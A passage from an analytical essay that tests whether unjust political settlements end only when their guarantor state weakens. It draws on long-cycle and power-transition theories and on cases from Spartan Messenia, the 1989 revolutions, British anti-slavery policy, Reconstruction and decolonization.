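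Modelski thought states could decide which of them leads without going to war. He expected democratic states to invent a peaceful procedure for this, and the leader's position could then come up for decision while the leader was still strong.

### Parity and dissatisfaction

Twenty years before Modelski's article, A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) offered a theory of great-power war that set no timetable. It rejected the usual view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. *Power Transition Theory*, by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, describes Organski's world as a hierarchy of states that cooperate or compete to varying degrees, and stresses the importance of each state's attitude to the status quo. War with the dominant state becomes likely when a challenger has nearly caught up with it and is also dissatisfied with the existing order. A much weaker state would expect to lose,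 and a state of equal strength that likes the rules has little to fight about. The United States overtook Britain's economy in the late nineteenth century without a war between them, which defenders of the theory explain by arguing that Americans were largely content with the order Britain led.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power. Their twenty cases were pairs of the strongest states over successive periods from 1860 to 1975. In ten cases, the two states were clearly unequal or neither was overtaking the other, and none of these led to war. In the other ten, one state was overtaking the other, and five of these led to war. If the five wars had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, the chance of all five falling in the overtaking group would have been about 1.6 percent.

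This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cases are not independent. A single world war can involve several pairs of states. Even in the overtaking group, peace was as common as war. Dissatisfaction is supposed to explain which of these cases ended in war, so researchers have to measure it before any war starts. If they infer it from the fact that a state fought, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

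Lebow and Valentino (2009) find little support for any of the main predictions of Organski's power transition theory in *Lost in transition*. They argue that no state has been able, for any length of time, to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers, and they find that power transitions are very rare. Part of this disagreement comes from how strictly one defines hegemony. Even so, if they are right, the dominant state in Organski's theory has hardly ever existed, and there have been very few transitions to learn from.

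Wars can also cause transitions. In the figures Goldstein reports, the United States passed Britain in naval strength in 1941, during the war that was supposed to decide Britain's successor. Britain was weaker in 1945 than in 1939 largely because it had fought that war.

The theory's most useful idea for the release-valve claim is that a guarantor can weaken without existing settlements being revised. This may happen when a satisfied state overtakes the guarantor.

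Dominant states may be overtaken partly because of their own mistakes. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that they find it hard to tell which state will become the challenger, partly because a rising state may be accommodating while it is still weak. Dominance itself can also lead a government to manage the rising state badly. A better-informed government might have made fewer of these mistakes, so being overtaken may be more avoidable than growth rates alone suggest.

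### How regular is the cycle?

The completed terms in the table lasted 86, 108, 104 and 122 years. These lengths are fairly regular, but there are only four, and other scholars would not accept the table's dates. Immanuel Wallerstein, who studied the world economy from a Marxist perspective, counted three hegemonies: the Netherlands in 1625–72, Britain in 1815–73 and the United States in 1945–67. Their starting dates are 190 and 130 years apart.

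Much of the difference comes from how scholars treat the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which devastated central Europe. Wallerstein looks for destructive land wars, so he treats it as the war that made the Dutch hegemonic. Modelski looks at sea power and puts it in the middle of the Dutch term. Jack Levy, a scholar of war whose comparison Goldstein reproduces, listed ten general wars since the sixteenth century. He uses "leading power" for a state that threatened to dominate Europe, such as France or Germany, while Modelski uses it for the naval power that led the coalition against that state. Scholars who use such different definitions are unlikely to agree on when the leading power declined.

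The naval threshold does not settle the matter either. In an early version of the index, which Thompson published in 1984, Britain's first term included more than half of the world's naval strength only from 1719 to 1723. Spain also had more than half from 1594 to 1597, but Boswell (1995), in *Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History*, leaves it off the list of leaders because its superiority was too brief. The result also depends heavily on what one counts. Mandle notes that Modelski and Thompson gave Britain 58 percent of world sea power in 1865, while a newer dataset based on the tonnage of a wider range of ships gives it 28.5 percent.

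The theory has also changed. In 1981 Modelski matched each term to two "long waves", periods of faster and slower economic growth lasting around fifty years. Goldstein objects that Modelski never explained why each term should contain two waves rather than one or three. By 1984 Modelski treated the economic and political cycles as separate processes. He and Thompson later joined them again, with one burst of innovation before each global war and another after it. Revising a theory is normal, but with so few cases almost any version can be made to fit. Even *War Cycles*, an article by researchers who look for recurring patterns, concedes after statistical criticism of the long-wave school that "tendencies" or "waves" might be better words than "cycles".

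Rasler and Thompson's account of global wars gives a more specific reason to doubt that the pattern will continue. They think these wars happened when competition at sea combined with a bid to dominate Europe by land. The state seeking to dominate Europe built up an army, the naval power organised a coalition against it, and usually another large state attacked it from the east. They consider a new bid to conquer Europe unlikely, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union divided the continent after 1945. So the conditions that produced the earlier wars may no longer exist, even if the cycle implies that another war is due.

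Britain's second term is hard to reconcile with any theory in which leaders must fall. Britain lost thirteen American colonies in 1783, during the deconcentration of its first term, but came out of the Napoleonic Wars stronger than before, with cotton and iron as its new leading industries. Modelski's theory allows for this because, in his view, a state declines when it fails to win the next term, and the theory does not fix how many terms a state may serve.

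A dip of this kind still counts as weakening, but its effects varied widely from place to place. While Britain was losing its lead at sea and then its American colonies, its East India Company was taking control of Bengal, bringing some twenty million or more people in eastern India into the empire in the same half-century that the American colonists left.

### Why hegemons last

The hegemonies Boswell studied lasted around fifty years. This is puzzling because, if rivals can copy an innovation, a leading economy should lose its advantage within a few years, as an ordinary company does in a competitive market. Boswell starts from this puzzle, which most accounts of decline ignore.

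He explains this by what he calls institutional inertia. Companies that have invested heavily in one way of producing things want to preserve the conditions that make it profitable. Companies elsewhere adopt similar structures because they have to do business with the leaders. Governments protect the arrangement with tariffs, embargoes and sometimes force. After a global war has ruined its competitors, the leading state can also shape a treaty order under which most other powerful states prosper when it does. All of this slows the spread of the leading state's advantages.

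The same inertia later works against the leader. Its companies have the most money invested in the old methods, so the next important industry tends to develop elsewhere. The leader gains when rival colonial empires break up, but it also pays for the protection of trade routes that its competitors use for free. Boswell concludes that decline is "essentially inevitable", although he does not think the cycle has a fixed length.

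If Britain really renewed itself, I would draw a weaker conclusion, that inertia makes decline inevitable only if no leader can reform faster than the inertia builds up. Boswell can reply that Britain in 1714–39 led at sea but was not hegemonic over the world economy, so its later success was a first hegemony and not a renewal. But that leaves him with only two completed hegemonies, the Dutch and the British, from which to infer that all hegemonies must end.

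### Measuring American decline

Mandle checked whether the United States now looks like Britain before 1914 by comparing both leaders with their main challengers, using each state's share of the world total. The composite index in the first row combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Material military power is the average of naval, air, land, and missile and nuclear strength.

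| Share of world total, percent | United States | China | Britain, 1885–1914 | Germany, 1885–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 15.3 to 13.3 (2002–2016) | 15.4 to 23.1 (2002–2016) | 21.6 to 13.8 | 11.4 to 15.8 |
| Naval tonnage | 44.6 to 40.8 (2010–2020) | 4.8 to 9.5 (2000–2020) | 29.9 to 31.8 | 5.7 to 13.7 |
| Material military power | 21.3 to 19.6 (2000–2022) | 5.5 to 7.6 (2000–2022) | 18.4 to 20.0 | 5.7 to 12.6 |

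The challengers look more alike than the leaders do. China and Germany both gained on every measure. But Britain's share of naval tonnage also rose slightly in the three decades before the First World War, and Mandle found no statistically significant trend in either leader's share of material military power. He therefore accepts that the long cycle may describe the rise of challengers better than the decline of leaders.

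Whether the United States has been overtaken depends on the measure. The composite index puts China far ahead, but it weights population and steel heavily, and Mandle cites research showing that it predicts the outcome of wars only slightly better than chance. At sea, the American share of world tonnage in 2020 was still more than four times China's. If the trends continued, China would have 14.2 percent in 2040 and the United States 36.6 percent. However, the index data end in 2016, and the naval data end too early to include China's third aircraft carrier, so these figures cannot show where the two countries stand in 2026.

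In *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers*, Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues (2025) compared empires over a much longer period. They fitted curves to the territorial growth and shrinkage of 29 empires since 600 BC, each of which had controlled at least 1.2 million square miles. They rescaled the curves to allow for different lifespans and used them to project that American primacy might reach a turning point between 2032 and 2067. They also found signs in the present-day United States that they associate with earlier declines, such as internal division and weakened alliances.

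Territory is a poor measure of American power, which has depended much more on trade, finance, technology and alliances. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss it in the qualitative part of their study, but it remains a problem for their projected dates. Their method also requires an end date for every empire, and a curve fitted to powers that all fell will predict that the next one falls too. The method therefore cannot test whether decline is inevitable, although it can suggest when decline might come.

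### Is decline inevitable?

Three of Modelski's world powers have lost their position as leaders, which is a very small sample. Even if each had had an even chance of leading forever, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three lost their position. Adding older empires enlarges the sample but biases it if historians choose empires whose ends they can date.

The claim that guarantors weaken does not depend on a regular cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading state has a 10 percent chance of losing its lead in each decade. Its chance of still leading after three centuries is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. Any constant risk, however small, makes eventual decline practically certain. But if the risk started at 10 percent and shrank by a tenth of its value every decade, the state would have about a 36 percent chance of never losing its lead.

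The main question is therefore whether a guarantor can keep reducing the risk. Rasler and Thompson see no reason in principle why a technological leader could not stay ahead indefinitely, but they think it unlikely, because rivals learn, old industries stop growing and successful institutions become rigid. These are good reasons to expect decline in a state surrounded by others that can copy it. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen to a guarantor that nobody could copy, and no such guarantor has yet existed.

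## Whether a guarantor's weakness was needed: four cases

Even if every guarantor weakens in time, the unjust settlements it upheld may have ended for other reasons. The release-valve claim is that they came up for revision because their guarantor weakened. That "because" can mean at least three things, with very different consequences for people whose guarantor stays strong.

### Necessary, sufficient, or a matter of timing

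Weakness is *necessary* if a settlement never comes up for revision while its guarantor is strong. It is *sufficient* if revision reliably follows once the guarantor weakens. It affects only the *timing* if the settlement would have ended anyway, but later.

Let *p* be the chance that a settlement comes up for revision in a given year when its guarantor is strong, and *q* the chance when the guarantor is weak. If weakness is necessary for revision, *p* is zero. If it is sufficient, *q* is close to 1. If it affects only the timing, *p* is above zero but smaller than *q*.

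When the yearly chance of revision stays constant, the average wait is one divided by that chance. If the chance is 1 percent under a strong guarantor (*p*) and 5 percent under a weak one (*q*), the average wait is 100 years under the strong guarantor and 20 under the weak one. A guarantor that never weakened would therefore prolong the injustice by about 80 years on average. That would be a grave harm to people held as slaves, but the injustice would still end. If *p* is zero, the settlement lasts at least as long as the guarantor stays strong. The argument from decline therefore requires *p* to be zero or very close to it. It doesn't require *q* to be high, because it is compatible with some unjust settlements outlasting their guarantor's strength.

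A guarantor can also be weak without having declined. In 1850 Brazil could not keep the Royal Navy out of its harbours, but it could not have done so in 1830 either. The release-valve claim is about guarantors that lost power they once had.

### Four channels

A guarantor's loss of power could reopen a settlement in at least four ways. First, the guarantor may run too short of money to enforce the settlement and withdraw its garrison, whatever it thinks of the people living there. Second, it may need soldiers, taxes or votes badly enough to make concessions in return. The people it has wronged then have something to bargain with, although the guarantor may try to take the concessions back once the danger has passed.

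A rival may also support the wronged people for its own reasons. France sent money, troops and a fleet to help the American rebels after 1778, mainly to hurt Britain. Finally, a peace conference may change the rules after the guarantor has lost a war. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland between them in 1795. The three empires holding Polish land all collapsed in 1917–18, and the peace conference in Paris confirmed Poland's restoration as an independent state.

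Several of these channels operated at once when the colonial empires ended. But none is unique to decline, since determined resistance or a close election can open some of them under a rising power too.

### What timing can show

If every guarantor eventually falls, a settlement can end during a decline by coincidence. Suppose a guarantor is strong for fifty years and then declines, and each settlement has a 1 percent chance of ending each year regardless of the guarantor's strength. About 60 percent of such settlements (0.99 to the 50th power) would still be standing when the decline began. They would all end during or after the decline, and a historian who listed them would see a striking pattern even though the decline had caused none of the endings.

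Better evidence comes from the timing within each case. If revision came before the loss of power, weakness probably didn't cause it, unless the guarantor's leaders saw the loss coming. If the guarantor had earlier been just as weak and had kept the settlement, weakness was not sufficient. It also helps to compare two settlements under one guarantor, and to find out what its leaders thought they could still do. Historians can't test the counterfactual directly, but this evidence can rule out some explanations.

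### The Messenian helots, 371–369 BC

By about 600 BC Sparta had conquered Messenia, the fertile country to its west. It made most of the people there helots, who farmed the land for Spartan citizens and had no right to leave it. This case fits the release-valve claim best, partly because Sparta could have lost Messenia several times before it did.

In 464 BC an earthquake devastated Sparta, and many helots rose. As Thucydides tells it in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, most of them were descendants of the conquered Messenians, and they held out on Mount Ithome. The Spartans were poor at sieges, so they called in their allies, including Athens, but soon sent the Athenians home for fear that the rebels would win them over. After ten years, by Thucydides' count, the rebels surrendered on condition that they could leave the Peloponnese. Any who came back would become the slave of whoever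 caught him.

Athens and Sparta later went to war, and in 425 the Athenians seized Pylos, on the Messenian coast, which gave runaway helots somewhere to go. Thucydides writes that the need to guard against the helots had always governed Spartan policy. He says the Spartans once invited the helots to pick out those who had fought best, so that they could be freed. The Spartans reasoned that the first to claim freedom would be the most likely to rebel. They selected about 2,000, who put on crowns and went round the temples to celebrate, and the Spartans then killed them.

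Athens was an unreliable sponsor. In its alliance with Sparta in 421 BC, it promised to help the Spartans with all its might if the slaves rose, according to the treaty text in the *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

Sparta's main problem was a shortage of citizens. It had about 8,000 in 480 BC and perhaps 1,500 a century later. At Leuctra in 371, the Thebans under Epaminondas killed about 400 of the 700 Spartan citizens who fought there, and Sparta could not replace them.

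Xenophon's *Hellenica* describes the invasion that followed in 370. The Thebans had come south to help their Arcadian allies, found no enemy there, and were preparing to go home. The Arcadians urged them to invade Spartan territory, but the Thebans hesitated until informants told them how few men Sparta had. Some of the perioeci, the free but voteless people of the surrounding towns, also offered to revolt if a Theban army appeared. As the invaders burned houses within sight of the city, the Spartans promised freedom to any helots who would fight for them. More than 6,000 reportedly enrolled, and the Spartans feared them until mercenaries and allied troops arrived.

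In 369 Epaminondas founded the city of Messene, and an independent Messenian state grew up around it. His motive was at least partly strategic. According to Ellopos' *History of Ancient Greece*, restoring the Messenians would put a bitterly hostile neighbour on Sparta's border. Plutarch writes in his *Lives* that the Spartans had neither the courage to contest the new city nor the ability to prevent it. Their king Agesilaus still turned down a Theban peace offer because he would not formally give up land he had already lost.

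Exiles came back from all over the Mediterranean. In *Description of Greece*, the travel writer Pausanias counts 287 years between the fall of Eira, the last Messenian stronghold, and their return. According to Pausanias, the revival of Athenian sea power before Leuctra had given Comon, the leader of a group of exiles in Libya, hope of getting his people back to Naupactus, where Athens had once settled them.

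| Date | Sparta's condition | Outside powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464 BC and after | Badly damaged by an earthquake | Allies helped Sparta | The rebels surrendered and left |
| 425 BC and after | Still the leading land power | Athens held a base in Messenia | Some helots escaped, but Sparta kept Messenia |
| 370–369 BC | Short of citizens and defeated at Leuctra | Thebes and its allies invaded | Messenia became independent |

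The comparison is imperfect, because an earthquake is a sudden blow rather than a relative decline, and a base at Pylos threatened Sparta much less than an invading army did. But it suggests that the Messenians needed both a weakened Sparta and a strong sponsor. The helots of Laconia, Sparta's home territory, show more clearly that weakness was not sufficient, even in the case that best suits the claim. Sparta was just as weak there, but Epaminondas founded no state for them, and most remained helots for well over a century.

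Sparta's weakness does look necessary for the freeing of Messenia. Nobody with a say in Spartan politics wanted to free it, since the citizens lived off its harvests. A campaign against helotage inside Sparta is hard to imagine, and the Spartans killed the helots who seemed most capable of leading one. If Sparta had won at Leuctra and kept up its numbers, it would probably have held Messenia until some other army was strong enough to take it.

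### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on eastern Europe after the Second World War. Soviet troops put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 more than half a million Soviet soldiers were still in the region. They stayed in their barracks while Poles voted against the Communist Party in June, East Germans crossed the Berlin Wall in November and Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December.

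One explanation, which would fall under the channel of unaffordable enforcement, is that Moscow could no longer afford its empire. Soviet growth had slowed badly since the early 1970s. The price of oil, the main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. The army was losing a war in Afghanistan, and the eastern European governments depended on cheap Soviet energy and owed Western banks large sums.

Some of the best evidence for it predates Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In December 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Minutes of a Politburo meeting that month record Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, opposing an invasion even if Solidarity took over, because Western sanctions would be too damaging. Andropov was no liberal, having supported the use of force in Hungary in 1956 as ambassador in Budapest. The Polish government imposed martial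 law itself, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have kept to this position. But Andropov's argument suggests that some Soviet leaders already doubted whether they could bear the consequences of an invasion.

The other explanation is that Gorbachev chose to let eastern Europe go. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation should have freedom of choice, and announced he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men. A different leader might have used force. On 4 June 1989, the day of the Polish election, Chinese troops were killing protesters around Tiananmen Square, though China was much poorer than the Soviet Union.

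The order of events also fits poorly with the release-valve claim. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book *Aftershocks*, in which the political scientist Seva Gunitsky links waves of regime change to sudden shifts in power among the leading states. One reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, found that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States on the composite index of national capability in the mid-1980s, and that its score slipped only slightly between 1985 and 1988. The steepest fall came in 1990–92, after Moscow had given up eastern Europe. Lascurettes argues that the end of communist rule there partly caused the loss of Soviet power, which would reverse the cause and effect in the release-valve claim.

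Gunitsky replies that he is willing to grant that Soviet domestic reforms caused the shock, but adds that Gorbachev never meant to abandon communism and was trying to modernise it to save it. This concession barely affects his argument, because his book is about what happens in other countries after a great power falls. It matters much more here, where a guarantor that reformed before it declined has to be distinguished from one that had to let go because it had declined.

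But Lascurettes's numbers cannot support so strong a conclusion. They come from the same index that put China far ahead of the United States in Mandle's comparison. It gives heavy weight to population and steel and omits computers, consumer goods and foreign debt. The score could therefore have stayed flat up to 1988 even if the economy was in serious trouble, and Gorbachev repeatedly complained about stagnation in his speeches at the time.

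The two explanations are also compatible. Economic weakness gave Gorbachev a reason to reform and to spend less on eastern Europe, but it left him able to use force. If the Politburo had picked a hardliner in 1985, the settlement could well have lasted another five or ten years. Gorbachev would have had less reason to change anything if the economy had been thriving, and he might never have got the job. Weakness probably brought forward the end of the settlement, possibly by decades. It is much harder to argue that the settlement would otherwise have stood indefinitely, because the Soviet Union had already withdrawn from one country while strong. In 1955 it pulled its troops out of eastern Austria in exchange for Austrian neutrality, although it had not installed a communist government there.

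### Britain and the slave trade, 1807–1867

Britain is the hardest case for the view that weakness is necessary. It guaranteed slavery in its own colonies, where the law treated people as property and British troops helped put down revolts. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies. For decades afterwards, the navy tried to stop other countries' slave trades.

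The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. Royal Museums Greenwich gives a figure of more than 1,500, but it counts only naval personnel, while Kaufmann and Pape also count soldiers and officials in West Africa.

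Most of the estimated cost is business that Britain gave up. The largest items are the slave trade itself, at 0.55 percent of national income a year, and lost exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54 percent. Patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent, and compensation to slave owners 0.09 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on how much British traders would have earned had they continued, which nobody can know precisely. The items in the estimate add up to 1.95 percent, but the printed total is 1.78 percent. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave-trade entry.

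The burden was still considerable. The £20 million Parliament paid to slave owners came to about 5 percent of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was patrolling against slavers.

#### Why a strong Britain acted

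Abolition stalled when Britain was in danger, although it should have advanced then if weakness had driven it. The House of Commons passed an abolition bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France began the next year. As Kaufmann and Pape describe, conservatives came to fear that any reform would encourage revolution at home, and bills to end the slave trade failed repeatedly between 1795 and 1805. In late 1805 the navy destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar. Abolition passed about sixteen months later, under a new government committed to it.

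Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, gives weakness a larger role. He traces the interest in abolition among reform-minded members of the ruling class to the humiliation of losing the American colonies. Kaufmann and Pape partly agree, since many Britons saw that defeat as God's punishment, which helps explain why a mass movement against the slave trade appeared in the 1780s. So the defeat may have helped start the campaign. But Britain had regained its lead at sea by the time the campaign succeeded, and losing Virginia had not made Jamaica any harder to hold.

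The historian Eric Williams raised a different objection in 1944, arguing that slavery in the sugar islands was already in economic decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Even if he was right, this would be a decline in the settlement's value, not in its guarantor's power. Kaufmann and Pape report that historians now regard the argument as discredited. Sugar production in the British West Indies did fall by nearly a quarter, but this was over the thirty-five years *after* 1807, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

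Kaufmann and Pape's own explanation is domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, formed the core of the movement. They worshipped outside the Church of England and resented its privileges. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and many believed God would punish England if it tolerated slavery. Sympathy for Africans mattered too, but Kaufmann and Pape think it would not have been enough to make people accept such high costs, since most Britons had thought slavery immoral for decades and had done nothing about it.

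The Dissenters were always a minority, but they became pivotal after the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, when they made up about 21 percent of the electorate. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties' vote shares was never more than 16 percent and was sometimes as small as 4, so a government that offended the Dissenters could easily lose the next election. In 1850 some members of Parliament tried to withdraw the African squadron and lost the vote. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on ending the patrols found that principled opposition to slavery was the main reason for supporting them.

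This is the concession channel, but the concession was meant to win support at home, at a time when Britain's position abroad was improving. The Tories who accepted abolition in 1807 wanted to look responsive to public opinion and so avoid more threatening reforms. Enslaved people also influenced British politics from a distance. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. The news disgusted many voters in Britain, and Parliament passed the emancipation act in 1833.

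#### Why Brazil gave way

In acting against foreign slavers, Britain was an outside power attacking a settlement that other governments upheld. After a petition with 750,000 signatures pushed the government to seek a universal ban, it first tried at the Vienna peace talks but won few useful concessions. The navy then pursued the ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers kept switching to the flags of countries whose ships the navy had no right to search. Between 1811 and 1850, they still shipped an average of about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic.

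In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil enacted an effective ban within a few months, and the largest remaining branch of the slave trade ended. Brazil had not declined in any obvious way. Britain had been far stronger for decades and had finally decided to use its strength. If Britain had been losing its naval lead in the 1840s, the trade to Brazil might well have lasted longer.

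### The end of Reconstruction, 1877

After the American Civil War, the federal government was the guarantor of Black citizens' rights in the defeated South. In 1867 Congress put ten Southern states under military command and required them to register Black men as voters. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, banned racial discrimination in voting. This settlement was not unjust in the working sense, because sharing the vote with Black neighbours did not deny white Southerners' basic interests, though many of them complained that outsiders had forced it on them. The case tests whether a guarantor has to weaken before it stops enforcing a settlement.

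Northern support for enforcement faded after a financial crash in 1873. The Democrats, who opposed Reconstruction, won the House of Representatives the following year. In April 1877 President Rutherford Hayes, who had just taken office after a disputed election, ordered federal soldiers away from the statehouses of South Carolina and Louisiana. The last Republican state governments in the South then collapsed.

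Black voter registration took longer to collapse. At first, white Democrats relied mostly on violence and fraud to control elections. From 1890, they rewrote state constitutions to include poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices. In Mississippi, about two-thirds of Black men of voting age had registered in 1867, but under 6 percent were registered in 1892, two years after the state adopted its new constitution. Louisiana still had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. After it changed its constitution in 1898, the number fell to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904.

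The United States was a rising power throughout this period. By the 1890s it had the largest economy in the world, and in 1898 it defeated Spain and took the Philippines. It had few soldiers in the South in 1877 because Congress had chosen to fund only a small army. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections. The Senate dropped it early the next year, when several western Republicans who cared more about silver coinage sided with the Democrats.

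Armed white groups in the Southern countryside killed Black voters and officials, which made federal enforcement harder. A defender of the release-valve claim could argue that federal power was therefore weak where it was most needed. But the government had suppressed such violence before. In 1871 President Grant suspended habeas corpus in part of South Carolina, and federal troops arrested hundreds of members of the Ku Klux Klan, which broke up in much of the region. The government could have done this again in the 1890s, when it had far greater resources.

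As in Britain, much depended on whose votes the governing party needed. No British government in the 1840s could safely ignore the opponents of slavery. The Republicans found in the 1890s that they could win the presidency and both houses of Congress with hardly any Southern seats, and most of them lost interest in protecting Black voters in the South.

Southern disenfranchisement then lasted about seventy years. It fits the working definition of an unjust settlement only awkwardly, because neighbours rather than outsiders imposed it. It met the other conditions, and it ended while the United States was one of the two strongest states in the world. Black Southerners organised, marched and went to jail, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. In Mississippi, Black voter registration rose from about 7 percent before the act to about 60 percent in 1967. Competition with the Soviet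 Union had made segregation an embarrassment abroad, which gave Washington an extra reason to act. That pressure came from having a rival and did not require the United States to have weakened.

### Which version survives

The easiest version of the claim to reject is that a guarantor's weakness is enough to change an unjust order. Sparta kept control of the helots of Laconia after losing those of Messenia, and it had put down the earlier revolt while recovering from an earthquake. A weakened guarantor may still be strong enough to hold people who have no ally.

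A guarantor's weakness is not always needed to revise an unjust order, because Britain freed the slaves in its own colonies at the height of its power. One could still call weakness necessary by counting any loss of will as weakness, but this would mean little more than that a settlement ends when its guarantor stops enforcing it.

A narrower version of necessity holds up much better. Weakness is most likely to be necessary where nobody inside the guarantor's own government has both the wish and the power to end the settlement. Elsewhere, it mostly affects when the settlement ends. In Sparta, everyone with political power benefited from helotage, and *p* was probably very close to zero. The Messenians had to wait for an army that Sparta could not beat. In Britain, people who wanted slavery gone could vote, petition and bring down a government, so *p* was well above zero even when the country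 was secure. The Soviet Union was somewhere in between. Its subjects in eastern Europe had no vote that mattered in Moscow, but a small group of men there could change the policy, and one of them eventually did.

Four hand-picked cases can disprove a claim that something never happens, but they cannot be used to estimate *p*. There is reason to think *p* is low even in open political systems. Kaufmann and Pape could find only one clear example of a state making heavy sacrifices for a moral aim abroad, Britain's campaign against the slave trade. They suspect that such efforts are rare because few societies will give up so much purely to benefit foreigners, and that they are most likely as part of a programme of reform at home. If they are right, people under a strong guarantor depend a good deal on luck, because their cause has to matter in someone else's domestic politics. Reconstruction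 shows that the same political bargaining can also take protection away from people who are legally entitled to it.

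## Decolonization and the question of whose decline

Western Europe's overseas empires allow a broader test of the release-valve claim than single cases do, because they governed well over a hundred territories and lost nearly all of them. Most of these territories meet the working test of an unjust settlement.

Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization*, place the decisive phase of decolonization in the three decades after the Second World War, though they say anticolonial unrest reached a new scale in the years after the First. Cooper (2025), in *Decolonizing Decolonization*, describes the result as a change from a world of fifty states and their subordinate territories to one of nearly two hundred legally equal states.

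The timing seems to favour the release-valve claim, but whether the empires fell during a decline depends on whose decline one means. During the Second World War, Germany occupied France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and Japan overran most of the European colonies in south-east Asia. Britain ended the war owing large sums to the United States, and even to India. The United States, however, ended it with a bigger lead over other countries than it had ever had.

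### Two guarantors

A colony had a colonial guarantor, the state whose officials governed it and whose troops put down its revolts. That state belonged to a wider order, and if the order had a hegemon, the hegemon could support that state's claim to the colony, ignore it or undermine it. *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System* describes how each leading state kept its own colonial "backyard".

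Sometimes the colonial power was also the strongest state in the world, as Britain was in 1857 when Indian soldiers and civilians rose against its rule across much of northern India. Any foreign state that wanted to help the rebels would have had to get past the Royal Navy, and none tried. British forces had crushed most of the resistance by the end of 1858.

When different states fill the two roles, one can weaken while the other grows stronger.

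| Territory | Colonial power | Leading state | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of mainland Spanish America | Spain, after a French invasion in 1808 | Britain, growing stronger | 1810–1825 |
| Philippines | United States | United States, near its peak | 1946 |
| India | Britain, heavily in debt | United States, near its peak | 1947 |
| Indonesia | Netherlands, recovering from occupation | United States, near its peak | 1949 |
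| Algeria | France, with a fast-growing economy | United States, still far ahead | 1962 |
| Angola and Mozambique | Portugal, worn out by colonial wars | United States, probably past its peak | 1975 |

The colonial power was clearly weak in four of these six cases, while the hegemon was past its peak in at most one. The release-valve claim therefore fits the cases fairly well if "guarantor" means the colonial power, but badly if it means the hegemon.

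The Philippines and Algeria are hard to reconcile even with the first version. The United States Congress passed a law in 1934 that promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition. American farm lobbies wanted to keep out Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and trade unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers. The country became independent on schedule in 1946, when no state could have forced the United States to leave, although the Americans kept military bases there.

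France was stronger when it gave up Algeria in 1962 than when it suppressed an uprising there in 1945. The uprising grew out of nationalist marches in and around Sétif in May 1945, as Germany surrendered. France had just emerged from four years of occupation, but its forces killed thousands of Algerians and restored control. By 1960 the French economy was growing quickly, and an army of more than 400,000 men had broken up most of the rebel units inside Algeria. President Charles de Gaulle nevertheless negotiated independence, and French voters approved it by a huge majority in 1962. One can still call this a decline, because France had lost rank since 1914, but that decline can't explain why the army held on in 1945 and left in 1962.

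The rest of the French empire followed a similar path. France governed 27 colonial territories in 1900 and 28 in 1945, according to *Visualizing Colonial Regimes* (2026), which charts changes in political regimes since 1900. The study also finds that colonial rule in general was unusually stable through the first half of the twentieth century and then collapsed abruptly. A defender of the release-valve claim could plausibly say that weakness takes a decade or two to have its effect, but a lag of flexible length makes the claim much easier to fit to any set of dates.

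### How the rate of independence changed

Independence dates cluster around 1960, but this may partly reflect how many colonies there were to free. The sociologist David Strang addressed this problem with event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The method uses a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an event happens in a given year to those who have not yet experienced it. If 100 colonies exist in January and 5 become independent by December, the hazard rate is 5 percent. If 19 of the remaining 95 become independent the next year, the rate rises to 20 percent. The yearly chances of revision under a strong and a weak guarantor, *p* and *q*, are also hazard rates.

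Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly over historical time but hardly at all with the age of the colony. For example, Jamaica had been under British control since 1655 and Uganda since 1894, but they became independent about two months apart in 1962.

This result counts against the claim, made by many colonial officials, that colonies matured under European guidance and left when they were ready. If that were right, older colonies would have been more likely to become independent than younger ones.

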